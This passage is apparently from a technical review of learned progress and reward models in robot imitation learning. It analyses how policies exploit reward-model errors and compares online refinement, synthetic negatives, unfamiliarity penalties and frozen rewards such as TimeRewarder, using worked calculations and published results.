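Rank2Reward learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of robot time. But Rank2Reward and the method it was compared with both train a discriminator on the policy's rollouts, so the comparison mainly shows the value of adding progress to a discriminator. Yang and colleagues would have had to run the ranking-only version on the arm as well to show how much the discriminator improves a progress model.

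#### ProgAgent's tests

Tan and colleagues trained ProgAgent on three simulated tasks in sequence. It succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at pressing a button, 73.5% at opening a door and 72.6% at closing a window. Rank2Reward's success rates were 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. An existing agent designed for learning tasks in sequence came much closer to ProgAgent, with 98.5%, 71.3% and 68.4%.

These results are weak evidence about whether online refinement helps, because ProgAgent also replays old experience and protects network weights that matter for earlier tasks. Tan and colleagues did test a version without push-back and report a substantial drop in performance, but only for the window task at the end of the sequence. They show the size of the drop in a bar chart and do not discuss how much it varied between runs.

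There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper. Its abstract mentions trials on a real robot, but all the experiments are simulated, and the limitations section lists transfer to physical robots as an open challenge. When the paper discusses how predicted progress changes during successes and failures, it describes how the curves "are expected" to look. *PROGRESSOR* and the goal-proximity experiments provide better evidence that updating the reward model can help.

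### The cost of counting successes as failures

All these methods count every attempt as inferior, including attempts that open the drawer. For push-back, we can calculate how much a successful frame loses. Consider a frame with an expert label of d, and suppose that a share w of its training samples come from rollouts and the rest from demonstrations. If the model currently predicts μ, the target is 0.9μ for the rollout samples and d for the expert samples. The mean that minimises the loss is the weighted average of the two targets:

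μ_new = (1 − w)d + 0.9wμ.

The prediction stops changing when μ_new equals μ, which gives

μ = (1 − w)d / (1 − 0.9w).

This resting point is 0.91d when half the samples come from rollouts and 0.53d when 90% do. The table compares push-back with the method of Lee and colleagues, which labels rollout samples 0 and so has a resting point of (1 − w)d.

| Share of samples from rollouts | Score with a rollout label of 0 | Score with push-back |
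|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90d | 0.99d |
| 50% | 0.50d | 0.91d |
| 90% | 0.10d | 0.53d |
| 99% | 0.01d | 0.09d |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Lowering all scores by the same proportion does no harm, because it keeps their order and only makes the reward smaller. Problems arise when the policy visits some states much more often than others, because the scores of those states fall further.

For instance, a policy might open the drawer quickly and then hold it open until the time limit. Rollouts could then supply 90% of the samples that show the drawer open, but only half of those that show it half open, because the arm only passes through that position on the way. With push-back, the open drawer would score 0.53 (its label is 1) and the half-open drawer would score 0.61 (its label is 0.667). A level reward would then give the policy more reward for stopping halfway than for opening the drawer fully.

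The error can correct itself. If the policy stops opening the drawer fully, recent rollouts contain fewer images of the open drawer, and the expert labels raise the score of those images again. The policy may then go back to finishing the task, and the score may fall once more. This cycle is one way that training the policy and the reward against each other can become unstable.

Something like this may have happened on the reaching task in *PROGRESSOR*. The policy reached a high success rate within the first 10% of training, but its return then declined. The researchers suggest that push-back kept penalising the agent after its behaviour came to resemble the expert's. The resting-point formula supports this explanation, since a successful policy on such an easy task would fill the rollouts with images of the goal. But the return also declined without push-back, though less sharply, so push-back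 can't be the whole cause. Plotting the score of a fixed set of goal images throughout training would test the explanation more directly.

#### Slowing the updates

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method lowers the scores of successful attempts, and write that stopping the updates early or reducing the learning rate over time can ease the problem. Both measures limit how far the scores fall by the end of training, but neither changes the value where the scores would settle if the updates went on for long enough.

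Changing the decay factor in push-back would move the resting point itself. With a factor of b, it becomes

μ = (1 − w)d / (1 − bw).

When 90% of the samples come from rollouts, raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score of a successful frame from 0.53d to 0.92d. But the model would also take about ten times as many rounds to lower the score of a newly discovered dead end by the same amount. A designer could start b at 0.9 and raise it as the policy improves, but would need some measure of success to know when to raise it. *PROGRESSOR* leaves varying b for future work.

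### Telling attempts apart by irrelevant features

The resting-point calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish demonstration images from rollout images. If it can, even a successful rollout may end up with a low score. Suppose the lamp above the drawer is slightly brighter during policy training than it was during the expert's recordings. The network can then give high scores to the expert's open drawer and low scores to the policy's. The images of the policy's success effectively become states whose samples all come from rollouts, so their resting point is 0.

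Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain why this problem can grow during training. At first the policy moves almost at random, and a discriminator can distinguish it from the expert by its behaviour. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two differ mainly in details such as lighting. A discriminator that keeps improving will then rely on those details, and its reward stays low whatever the agent does.

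Yang and colleagues found a related weakness in Rank2Reward, whose discriminator is sensitive to background changes and moving scenes. They also list the difficulty of keeping adversarial training stable as a limitation. This is difficult partly because the reward changes while the policy is learning. An action that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn a low one later, so the policy's estimates of future reward go out of date.

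The same difficulty could arise outside robotics. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) is about learning to reason from demonstrations. If a critic, a model that judges answers, keeps training to distinguish expert answers from a language model's own, it could learn to recognise the expert's phrasing. It would then give a low score to a correct answer written in a different style.

According to Xu and Denil, earlier work tried to stop discriminators from using irrelevant details by shrinking the discriminator, limiting the information it receives, or randomly altering the training images. Lee and colleagues tested spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It raised the state-only discriminator's success on the block-picking task from 1.4% to 14.6%, still far below the 75% achieved by their progress method. But the progress model is also trained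 to score rollouts 0, so its training still partly rewards using features that merely identify rollouts.

### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose a more direct remedy. They argue that a discriminator should treat rollouts as unlabelled instead of negative, because rollouts include both successes and failures. The discriminator can then learn to distinguish success from failure instead of expert from policy. This is called positive-unlabelled learning because only positive examples are labelled.

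Let D(s) be the predicted probability that a state belongs to a successful attempt, and let η be the share of successes among the rollouts. If someone had labelled all the failures, the loss would be

η × E_success[−ln D] + (1 − η) × E_failure[−ln(1 − D)].

Nobody has labelled the failures, but we can calculate the second term without labels. The average over all rollouts includes both successes and failures, and the demonstrations show what the successes contribute. Subtracting that contribution leaves the failures:

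(1 − η) × E_failure[−ln(1 − D)] = E_rollout[−ln(1 − D)] − η × E_expert[−ln(1 − D)].

Suppose 30% of the rollout states come from successes, and D is 0.8 for successes and 0.1 for failures. Then −ln(1 − D) is 1.609 for a success and 0.105 for a failure, and its average over all rollouts is 0.557. Subtracting the demonstration term, 0.3 × 1.609 = 0.483, leaves 0.074, which is the failures' contribution (0.7 × 0.105). The loss therefore no longer penalises the discriminator for giving successful rollouts a high score.

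If η is correct and successful rollouts look like the demonstrations, the best output for a state is

D(s) = η × d_e(s) / d_π(s).

If only successful attempts visit a state, d_π equals η × d_e there, so D is 1 no matter how many rollouts pass through it. By contrast, GAIL's discriminator would settle at 0.5 for a state that the policy and the expert visit equally often.

This formula can fail if the neural network memorises the demonstrations. As D approaches 1 on the expert's frames, the subtracted term grows without limit and the loss falls toward minus infinity. Xu and Denil therefore use a correction that Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017. The true contribution of the failures can't be negative, so the correction stops the estimate of it from falling below a limit at or just under zero.

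#### Choosing the share of successes

The method needs a value for η, but the true share usually rises from near 0 to near 1 as a policy learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same kind of loss with η fixed at 0.5. A constant is easier to justify there because offline learning uses a fixed set of recordings.

The example above shows what happens in online training if η stays at 0.5. When only 10% of the rollout states come from successes, the estimated contribution of the failures is −0.549, an impossible value that triggers the correction. When 80% come from successes, the estimate is 0.504 instead of the correct 0.021. Most of this excess comes from successful rollouts, so training lowers their scores again, though less than if it treated all rollouts as failures.

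Unfamiliar successes are also a problem, because the calculation assumes that successful rollouts are distributed like the demonstrations. If the policy opens the drawer in two strokes, the demonstrations contain no similar frames whose contribution could be subtracted, so the discriminator treats the new method as a failure, as an ordinary discriminator would.

#### Marking where a reward model is reliable

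Xu and Denil also use positive-unlabelled learning to protect an existing reward model. In this version, the discriminator predicts whether the model's score for a state is reliable. The positive examples are the states on which the reward model trained, because its accuracy there is easy to check, and the rollouts are again unlabelled. The agent receives

the learned reward r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

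provided that r is never negative.

This rule would change the rewards given to the policy but not the progress model's scores. An empty gripper with a score of 0.7 would receive no reward if the discriminator classified it as unreliable, while an open drawer that looked like the expert's would receive its full score. The rule would need adjusting for Rank2Reward's ranking term. That term is always negative, so a reward of 0 in an unreliable state would be higher than the reward in any reliable one.

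Xu and Denil tested their methods on a standard benchmark task and two robot manipulation tasks with camera images. They report that the methods outperformed a GAIL baseline by a large margin and improved reward models trained on human-provided rewards. They did not use progress models trained on the order of frames. Neither *PROGRESSOR* nor *ProgAgent* uses positive-unlabelled learning as a baseline, so whether that method would have prevented the decline on the reaching task remains untested.

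## Can caution be built in without data from the policy?

Online refinement lowers a state's reward only after the policy has reached that state. A designer can instead make the reward model cautious before the policy's first rollout, either by turning the demonstrations into artificial failures and training the model to score them lower, or by reducing the reward for states that look unlike those in the demonstrations. Both methods avoid the instability of updating the reward while the policy learns, but neither trains the model on real failures.

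### Perturbed demonstrations

The reversed frame pairs in TimeRewarder are one kind of synthetic negative. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, make another kind by adding random noise to the expert's states and actions. Their reward does not predict progress. It scores a state-action pair by how often the expert visits it and what follows, using a quantity called the successor representation. For a starting pair (s, a), this is the discounted number of times the expert will visit each pair (x, b) from then on:

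M(s, a, x, b) = E[sum over t of γᵗ × 1(sₜ = x and aₜ = b)].

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a single visit three steps from now adds 0.9³, or 0.729.

Counting exact visits is impossible when states are continuous, so the method counts features instead. A network turns each state into a list of features and adds the action, which gives a vector φ(s, a). The successor representation is then also a vector, and it satisfies

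M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[M(s′, a′)],

where (s′, a′) is the expert's next state and action. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides on the recorded transitions. The reward r(s, a) is the length of the vector M(s, a).

This length is only a rough measure of how often the expert visits a pair. The state features are never negative and sum to 1, so if the expert's behaviour continued forever with γ = 0.9, the state part of M would sum to 10 for every pair. The length would be 10 if all of that sum fell on one feature, but 7.07 if it were split evenly between two. The reward therefore also depends on how varied the expert's future states are. Azad and colleagues leave to future work a theoretical justification for using the length as a reward.

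To make a synthetic negative, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to a recorded pair, which gives (s̃, ã). The loss for this example is

[r(s̃, ã) − α × r(s, a)]², with α = exp(−‖φ(s, a) − φ(s̃, ã)‖ / σ²).

The factor α shrinks as the perturbed pair moves away from the original. With σ = 0.3, a pair at a distance of 0.05 should get 57% of the original reward, and one at 0.2 should get 11%. The total loss also includes a term for predicting the next state's features and a penalty on rewards above 1.

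#### Results with fixed recordings

Azad and colleagues tested the reward mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy cannot explore. The table gives some of their results with SparseQL, one of two offline algorithms they used. The scores are averages over five training runs, scaled so that 100 is about the expert's level. The recordings for the last three tasks contain no true rewards.

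| Task | Behavioural cloning | True reward | SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 71.4 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| Opening a door | 76.9 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammering a nail | 114.3 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
| Picking up a cube | 91.8 | – | 96.7 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | – | 71.0 |
| Turning a tap | 20.3 | – | 51.6 |

The learned reward worked about as well as the true one on most tasks, and it clearly beat behavioural cloning on the last two. But for each run the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best in evaluation rollouts with the true score, which someone with only recordings could not do. Offline algorithms also tend to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so it has few chances to exploit the reward.

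Two other experiments bear more directly on overestimation. In the first, Azad and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to expert recordings of a robot hand moving a ball, then summed the learned reward over each recording. The corrupted recordings scored nearly as high as the originals when the model was trained without the synthetic negatives, but training with them made the total drop at the first noise level and then fall steeply. This shows that the training had its intended effect, but not how the model would score other kinds of error, because the test used the same kind of noise as the training. In the second experiment, adding the negatives gave similar or better policies on the three cube and tap tasks.

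Adding random noise to a recording of a drawer being opened produces states in which the gripper is a little to the left or right of the expert's path. It is very unlikely to produce a long sequence in which an empty gripper moves back from the cabinet. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only local and that an agent exploring far from the demonstrations may find inflated rewards. When they trained a simulated running robot online with the frozen reward, it did notably worse than with the true reward, even when they used the negatives. More noise would cover a wider area, but large values of β tended to lower performance in their tests.

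### Playing a clip backwards

Rewinding a video produces a more realistic kind of failure. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. If the clip stops just as the gripper closes and then runs backwards, it looks as though the robot tried to grasp the cup and dropped it.

Their reward model takes a written instruction and all the frames so far, and predicts progress between 0 and 1. They make a synthetic negative by cutting a clip of T frames at a random frame i and appending the k frames before it in reverse order. Frame t of the forward part is labeled t/T, and the t-th rewound frame is labeled (i − t)/T. In the ten-frame drawer recording, cutting at frame 7 and rewinding three frames gives labels that rise from 0.1 to 0.7 and then fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. They also pair videos with the wrong instruction and label every frame in those videos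 0.

Each image keeps the same label whether the clip runs forwards or backwards (frame 4 is always labelled 0.4), so the rewound clips do not teach the model to give any particular image a lower score. They instead stop a model that sees the whole sequence from just raising its prediction with every new frame. A related result supports this reading. The network ranked successful and failed rollouts less accurately when the researchers told it the position of every frame instead of only the first, probably because it learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed.

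Rewinding made the model better at ranking rollouts. Zhang and colleagues collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies at various stages of training, on 17 Meta-World tasks outside the training data. The rank correlation between the model's rewards and the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. The best competing model reached 0.47. With only two videos of each type per task, these figures are approximate.

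Policies trained with the full method succeeded in 79% of attempts on eight unfamiliar simulated tasks, about twice the rate achieved with the best competing reward model. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. These results do not show how much rewinding contributed, because the version without it was tested only on how it scored videos. A person also signalled when the robot had succeeded, which gave a bonus and ended the rollout, so the policy did not learn from the progress model alone.

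Every image in a rewound clip still comes from a successful demonstration, so the clips can show a gripper letting go of the drawer and retreating, but not one that has closed beside the handle.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

To penalise unfamiliar states, a designer needs a measure of how much a state differs from the demonstrations, but does not have to imagine particular failures. One approach estimates the support of the expert's behaviour, meaning the set of state-action pairs the expert could produce.

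Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, do this with two networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second trains to reproduce the first network's outputs on the expert's state-action pairs, and usually does so poorly elsewhere. If L is the squared difference between their outputs, the reward is

r(s, a) = exp(−σ₁L),

where σ₁ is a positive constant. The reward is close to 1 for familiar pairs and close to 0 for very unfamiliar ones.

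A pair can be unfamiliar even when the difference is small. Suppose the expert always moves along a line, with position p and a sideways offset q of 0. If the random function is 2p + 3q, a second function trained to match it only on the line may learn 2p. At an offset of 0.5, the squared difference is 2.25, and with σ₁ = 1 the reward falls to 0.11. But if the random function is 2p, the second function matches it everywhere, and the difference is zero at every offset. Wang and colleagues therefore compare many random outputs at once, so that some are likely to differ in any given direction.

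On a simulated driving task with one human demonstration, the method drove an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, out of a full track of 7,485, compared with 1,033 for behavioural cloning and 795 for GAIL. The reward was near zero in or just before collisions, and rollouts that ended in such states received an extra penalty. But on two of five simulated movement tasks, the method worked well only if the policy started from behavioural cloning. An untrained policy that is far from everything the expert did gets a reward near zero whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) identifies the same weakness, and *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that performance suffers when expert data are sparse.

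*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) instead trains an ensemble of policies to copy the expert and uses the variance of their predictions as a penalty. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the usual form of the reward, which is +1 if the variance is at most a threshold q and −1 otherwise. The threshold is a high percentile of the variance on the expert's data, so nearly all of the demonstrations receive +1.

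#### An ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested DRIL on a simulated racing car that steers from images. For one type of policy, the variance often stayed below the threshold even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track. The reward was therefore close to +1 at most steps and provided little signal for choosing between actions.

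With 20 demonstrations, the best result came from another type of policy. Its average score rose from 437 after behavioural cloning to 802 at its best checkpoint, then fell to 218 by the end of training. Larger ensembles did not eliminate this decline. The researchers needed the true score to find the best checkpoint. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

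Part of the problem may be in how they measured disagreement. For an action a and a matrix Σ of the ensemble's variances and covariances, they use

u = aᵀΣa.

If the car does not steer, accelerate or brake, a and u are both zero, however much the five policies disagree. Coasting with the wheel straight therefore always earns +1. This follows from the formula, and the paper does not report whether any policy exploited it.

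A more basic problem is that the networks in an ensemble of progress models can all learn the same spurious cue, because they usually have the same design and train on the same demonstrations. Suppose five networks predict progress from the gripper's distance to the cabinet. Each predicts 0.333 when the gripper is at the closed drawer, and for every centimetre the gripper moves back, their predictions rise by 0.0210, 0.0215, 0.0220, 0.0225 and 0.0230 respectively. If an empty gripper moves back 45 cm, the average prediction is 1.32, but the drawer is still shut and the true progress is at most 0.333. The error is about 31 times the predictions' standard deviation of 0.03, so subtracting the standard deviation, as in the goal-proximity method, would hardly change the score.

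Training the networks on different random samples of the demonstrations does not prevent them from making the same error, because the gripper and the drawer move together in every sample. Disagreement between the networks does not reveal errors they all share.

#### Cautious estimates from offline data

Newer methods apply caution to estimates of future reward. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) learns from fixed recordings by alternating between two steps. It first estimates the value of each action under the current reward, penalizing high values for actions outside the data. It then adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions more probable under those values. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses similarly pessimistic values to keep a learner near the expert, but it also trains on the learner's rollouts.

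*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds the caution into the reward itself. If v(s) is the value of a state, every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited must satisfy

v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − r(s, a) ≥ δ.

Taking an unrecorded action must therefore be worse than following the best policy by at least the margin δ. The paper proves that a policy's loss grows in proportion to δ and to the time it spends on unrecorded state-action pairs. The rule applies equally to actions that lead to a dead end and to actions that lead to a better route nobody demonstrated.

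### When caution blocks a better route

Experts often have good reason not to take the best route. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) consider a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The demonstrations reach the goal, but the robot could get there faster by moving along several axes at once. A penalty on unfamiliar states discourages the robot from doing so.

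The effect depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of a level reward with a limit of 50 steps, the route to the goal earned 40.5 and the overrated dead end earned 43.2. Suppose the route to the goal is the expert's, and the agent loses λ for every step in an unfamiliar state. The dead end earns 43.2 − 50λ, because the agent stays there. An unfamiliar shortcut that reaches the goal in 10 steps earns 45.5 − 9λ, because only the nine states before the goal are unfamiliar.

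| Penalty per unfamiliar step | Expert's route | Dead end | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| λ = 0.1 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 44.6 |
| λ = 0.6 | 40.5 | 13.2 | 40.1 |

Without a penalty, an agent that has not found the shortcut prefers the dead end to the expert's route. A penalty weight of 0.1 makes the dead end worse than the expert's route and leaves the shortcut best. A weight of 0.6 makes the shortcut worse than the expert's route too, so the agent can do no better than copy the expert. Any weight between 0.054 and 0.556 ranks the shortcut first, the expert's route second and the dead end last, but a designer who has seen only the demonstrations does not know these limits.

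There may also be no weight that blocks the dead end without blocking the shortcut. The example assumes that the two are equally unfamiliar. If the dead end looks so much like the demonstrations that it receives only 5% of the full penalty, blocking it requires a weight above 1.08, but a weight of 0.556 already blocks the shortcut. This can happen when the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong score.

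### Filling in labels between familiar states

Li and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by giving some unfamiliar states a positive label. Their method does need the policy's rollouts, unlike the synthetic negatives and support estimates above. It starts from the goal-proximity model of Lee and colleagues, but no longer labels every rollout frame 0:

1. Run the model several times on each rollout state, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure the variance of its predictions.
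2. Count a state as familiar if its variance is below the largest variance found on any expert state.
3. Find stretches of a rollout that start and end in familiar states, and fill in the labels between them.
4. Label all remaining rollout states 0.

This is called temporal interpolation because the new labels depend on when the agent passed through each state. Suppose the expert takes six steps from gripping the handle to opening the drawer, and the agent does it in three. The familiar states at the two ends have 6 and 0 steps remaining, so the method assigns 4 and 2 to the two states between them. With δ = 0.95, the labels along the new route are 0.735, 0.815, 0.903 and 1.

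These labels have little effect on the return because the method uses a difference reward. Without discounting, both routes earn 0.265 whatever the labels in between. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.258, while the shortcut earns 0.262 with the interpolated labels and 0.245 if its middle states are labelled 0. The labels matter more for exploration. If the middle states are labelled 0, the agent's first step off the expert's path earns −0.735, and later steps earn nothing until it reaches the goal.

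In a grid maze, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically and needed 32 steps. The agent could also move diagonally, so it could finish in 24. Li and colleagues report an average of 25.2 steps for their method, while every other method they tested took more than 32. In a second maze, the expert could accelerate only slowly and took about 264 steps. Their method took about 100 and the original goal-proximity method took 113, so labelling rollouts 0 did not prevent the agent from greatly improving on this expert. The results may differ between the mazes because a faster agent can still pass through many of the same positions as the expert, whereas the diagonal route in the grid maze leads through cells the expert never entered.

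The researchers also trained a policy in simulation to pick up a cube and ran it on a real WidowX robot arm. The demonstrations came from a controller that moved the simulated arm along one axis at a time. The policy finished in 12 seconds, while behavioural cloning took 100 seconds. The other methods failed to learn the task in simulation. The policy received the cube's exact position instead of camera images, and the cube started in one of only three places, so the trial did not test whether the method can judge familiarity from images.

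Interpolation can also spread an error. If the model consistently scores a dead end at 0.9, the variance there may be low enough for the state to count as familiar. The states leading to it would then get rising labels. To limit early mistakes, the method at first replaces all interpolated labels with 0 and phases them in during training. Without this step, the agent failed to learn a simulated picking task. The method was also sensitive to how long the model trained on the demonstrations beforehand. In the grid maze, training for ten rounds instead of two raised the average from 25.2 steps to 33.5, which is longer than the expert's route.

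## Can the reward model be frozen before the policy is trained?

Before the policy's first rollout, synthetic negatives and penalties for unfamiliar states make a reward model less likely to give high rewards to states the expert never reached. If they reduce these errors enough, a designer could freeze the model before training the policy.

A frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed objective. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past steps with their rewards and learn from them repeatedly, so changing the reward model makes the stored rewards outdated. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) recomputed the stored rewards after every update in its experiments with a changing reward. A frozen model avoids this work. It can also be used to train a second policy, perhaps with a better algorithm, and the two policies' returns are comparable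 because they come from the same reward function.

A designer can also inspect a frozen model before the policy trains and know that the policy will train on the same function. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows why this is useful. The researchers trained networks to reproduce a known reward on steps taken by an expert policy in simple grid worlds and Atari games. In one grid world, the network's outputs closely matched the true reward on the kind of steps it had trained on, but a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, the network would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal, which would have given a true return of 0.

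Once the reward model is frozen, nothing corrects the errors the policy encounters. If the model scores an empty gripper at 0.9, it will still do so after a million steps, however often the policy returns to that state.

### TimeRewarder's results

The best evidence for freezing a progress model comes from TimeRewarder, which predicts the signed distance in time between two frames. Liu and colleagues started with an image network pretrained on captioned images using CLIP. They fine-tuned all of its parameters on 100 expert videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, such as pressing a button or pushing a kettle with a stick. They then froze the whole model and used it to train policies.

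The policies achieved nearly perfect success on nine of the ten tasks within 200,000 interactions with the simulator. TimeRewarder also had the highest final success rate and the fastest learning on nine tasks. These results are averages over eight training runs.

On those nine tasks, TimeRewarder beat the state-only version of GAIL, whose discriminator keeps training on the policy's rollouts. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and success signal, so a frozen reward can do better than an updated one. But the two also predict different things, so the comparison does not show whether updates would have improved TimeRewarder.

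The choice of demonstrations may have helped. Liu and colleagues widened the range of starting positions for the robot and the objects because some competing methods do well only when the policy and the expert start from nearly the same image. The wider range also gives a progress model labels in more states, so it has to extrapolate to fewer.

Success rates fell when Liu and colleagues trained the image network from scratch instead of pretraining it, although TimeRewarder still did better than Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR, also trained from scratch. To test how much robot data the reward model needs, they took three tasks and combined a single Meta-World demonstration with 20 videos of a person doing a real version of the task. Policies had low success rates when the reward model trained on either source alone, but did much better when it trained on both.

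### Why the reversed pairs matter

TimeRewarder's synthetic negatives are frame pairs in reverse order. Without them, policies did much worse on the kettle and basketball tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring failed grasps as partial success.

Removing the reversed pairs also prevented the model from giving negative rewards, because it then predicted only distances between 0 and 1. Suppose closing the gripper on the ball earns 0.05. With signed distances, opening it again can earn −0.05, so that ten cycles of closing and opening earn nothing in total. With forward distances only, opening it earns at least 0, so ten cycles earn at least 0.5, half of the progress reward for the whole task. The policies may have failed because the model overrated failed grasps, because repeating movements earned reward, or for both reasons. Comparing the learned reward for failed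 grasps with the reward for repeated ones would help distinguish these explanations.

Two other design choices affected success. Sampling all frame distances equally, instead of favouring short ones, lowered success on the kettle and window-opening tasks, which require precise movements. Predicting the distance directly, instead of dividing it into bins, caused large drops in success on the basketball task and on removing a nut from a peg. Liu and colleagues explain that these tasks have a long preparation followed by a short decisive action, such as lifting the ball, and that direct prediction smooths over that moment. The exact number of bins made little difference.

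#### Adding reversed pairs to PROGRESSOR

If reversed pairs were the main reason for TimeRewarder's success, they should also help other progress models. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding similar examples to PROGRESSOR, which predicts the position of a current frame relative to an initial frame and a goal frame. The current frame normally falls between the other two, but in the added examples it comes before the initial frame, so its position is negative.

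Policies trained with the modified model did noticeably better at closing a window and opening a drawer. They still did much worse than policies trained with TimeRewarder on the basketball and kettle tasks, the same two on which TimeRewarder needed its reversed pairs. The pairs therefore seem to be necessary but not sufficient for those two tasks.

Liu and colleagues blame the structure of PROGRESSOR's labels. A label now depends on how far apart the initial and goal frames are, as well as on how far back the current frame is. In the ten-frame drawer recording, frame 1 has a label of −2 if the initial frame is 7 and the goal is 10:

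(1 − 7) / (10 − 7) = −2.

If the initial frame is 9, the label is −8. TimeRewarder's labels for going back from these frames to frame 1 are −0.667 and −0.889, and they never go below −1. The uneven scale could make the modified PROGRESSOR harder to train. But PROGRESSOR also gives a reward based on the current level of predicted progress, so a policy can keep collecting reward by holding a failed grasp. Converting its predictions to a difference reward would test whether using a level reward matters more than the scale of the labels.

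### How much depends on the success signal

TimeRewarder's main results come from policies trained with both the learned reward and a bonus for true success. This bonus can make up for serious errors in a frozen reward model.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example can still reach its goal in 20 steps or a dead end in 5, but the dead end is now scored at 0.95. With a difference reward and γ = 0.99, reaching the dead end earns 0.931 and reaching the goal only 0.910. The largest progress reward is 0.19 per step, and the bonus is ten times that, or 1.9. Given once at the goal, the bonus adds about 1.6 after discounting, for a total of about 2.5. The model still overrates the dead end, but once the policy has found the goal, returning there earns more than going to the dead end. Liu and colleagues found that performance was not sensitive to the size of the bonus.

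The success bonus makes the experiment a weaker test of whether a policy will exploit a frozen reward. It doesn't explain why TimeRewarder did better than the other learned rewards, because they received the same bonus. The main comparison also has no policy trained on the success bonus alone, so it doesn't show how much the progress reward adds on each task.

Liu and colleagues report no successes in their runs without the success signal, but they do not specify which methods this covers. The statement comes right after they introduce another baseline, BCO, which infers the expert's actions from video, so it could refer to BCO alone. The more natural reading is that none of the methods succeeded, including TimeRewarder. If so, the nearly perfect success rates depend on the success signal, at least with such short training.

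In a second simulator, ManiSkill3, the policies may have been trained without a success signal. Liu and colleagues write that they trained policies to push a cube "based purely on these rewards", and report that TimeRewarder did well. But they also describe the setup as identical to the one in Meta-World, where the main results include a success signal. If the ManiSkill3 policies had no such signal, this experiment is the best evidence that TimeRewarder can work without one, though it covers only one task.

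### Comparing frozen and updated progress rewards

*PROGRESSOR* calls online training on data from non-experts crucial for robust performance. TimeRewarder's results seem to contradict this, but the two papers' experiments differ in many ways.

| | TimeRewarder's main experiments | PROGRESSOR's simulated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | frozen | updated with push-back, or frozen in one comparison |
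| True success signal | yes | no |
| Length of policy training | 200,000 interactions | 1.5 million steps |
| Image network | ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP | ResNet34 |
| Type of reward | difference | level |
| Reversed pairs | yes | no |
| Training runs per task | 8 | 5 |

The success signal is probably the most important difference, because it gives a policy a correct reward that can outweigh errors in the learned reward. PROGRESSOR's policies had no such signal, and they trained 7.5 times as long, which gave them more time to find states that the reward model overrates. The network and the type of reward could matter too, since both affect how large the errors are and how much a policy gains from them.

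The two sets of tasks overlap only in opening a door and opening a drawer. Push-back helped PROGRESSOR more with the door than with the drawer, so the need for updates depended on the task even in PROGRESSOR's own experiments.

Liu and colleagues also ran PROGRESSOR in their own setup, with the same image network, success signal and training length as TimeRewarder. This removes several of the differences, but they do not say whether push-back was active. If it was, TimeRewarder did better than a progress model that kept learning from rollouts. Otherwise, the comparison was between two frozen models and gives no evidence about the effect of updates. The short training would not necessarily have disadvantaged push-back, because on two tasks in *PROGRESSOR*, the method overtook the baselines within 150,000 steps.

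A cleaner experiment would train TimeRewarder with and without updates to the reward model, and run each version with and without the success signal. If updates helped only without the success signal, both papers' findings could hold in their own settings. Running all four versions for 1.5 million steps would also show whether the frozen reward fails later in training.

### Frozen rewards from video prediction

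Another kind of frozen reward has worked without any task reward. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which trains a model to predict the next frame of expert videos. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to the frame the agent actually sees:

r = ln p(next frame | previous frames) + β × exploration bonus.

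This reward measures how expected the agent's latest step is rather than how much progress the agent has made, so a step at the beginning of a task can earn the same reward as one at the end. But the model was also trained only on successful behaviour, and a policy can exploit its errors in a similar way.

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 simulated movement and control tasks, seven Atari games and six robot manipulation tasks. On the control tasks, it nearly matched an expert trained with full state information and a dense reward. On the manipulation tasks, it did better than a policy trained on the very sparse true reward. It also beat a method whose discriminator kept training on rollouts. So a policy can learn well from a frozen reward without a success signal, although the expert videos came from the same environments and covered them well.

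#### Why the exploration bonus matters

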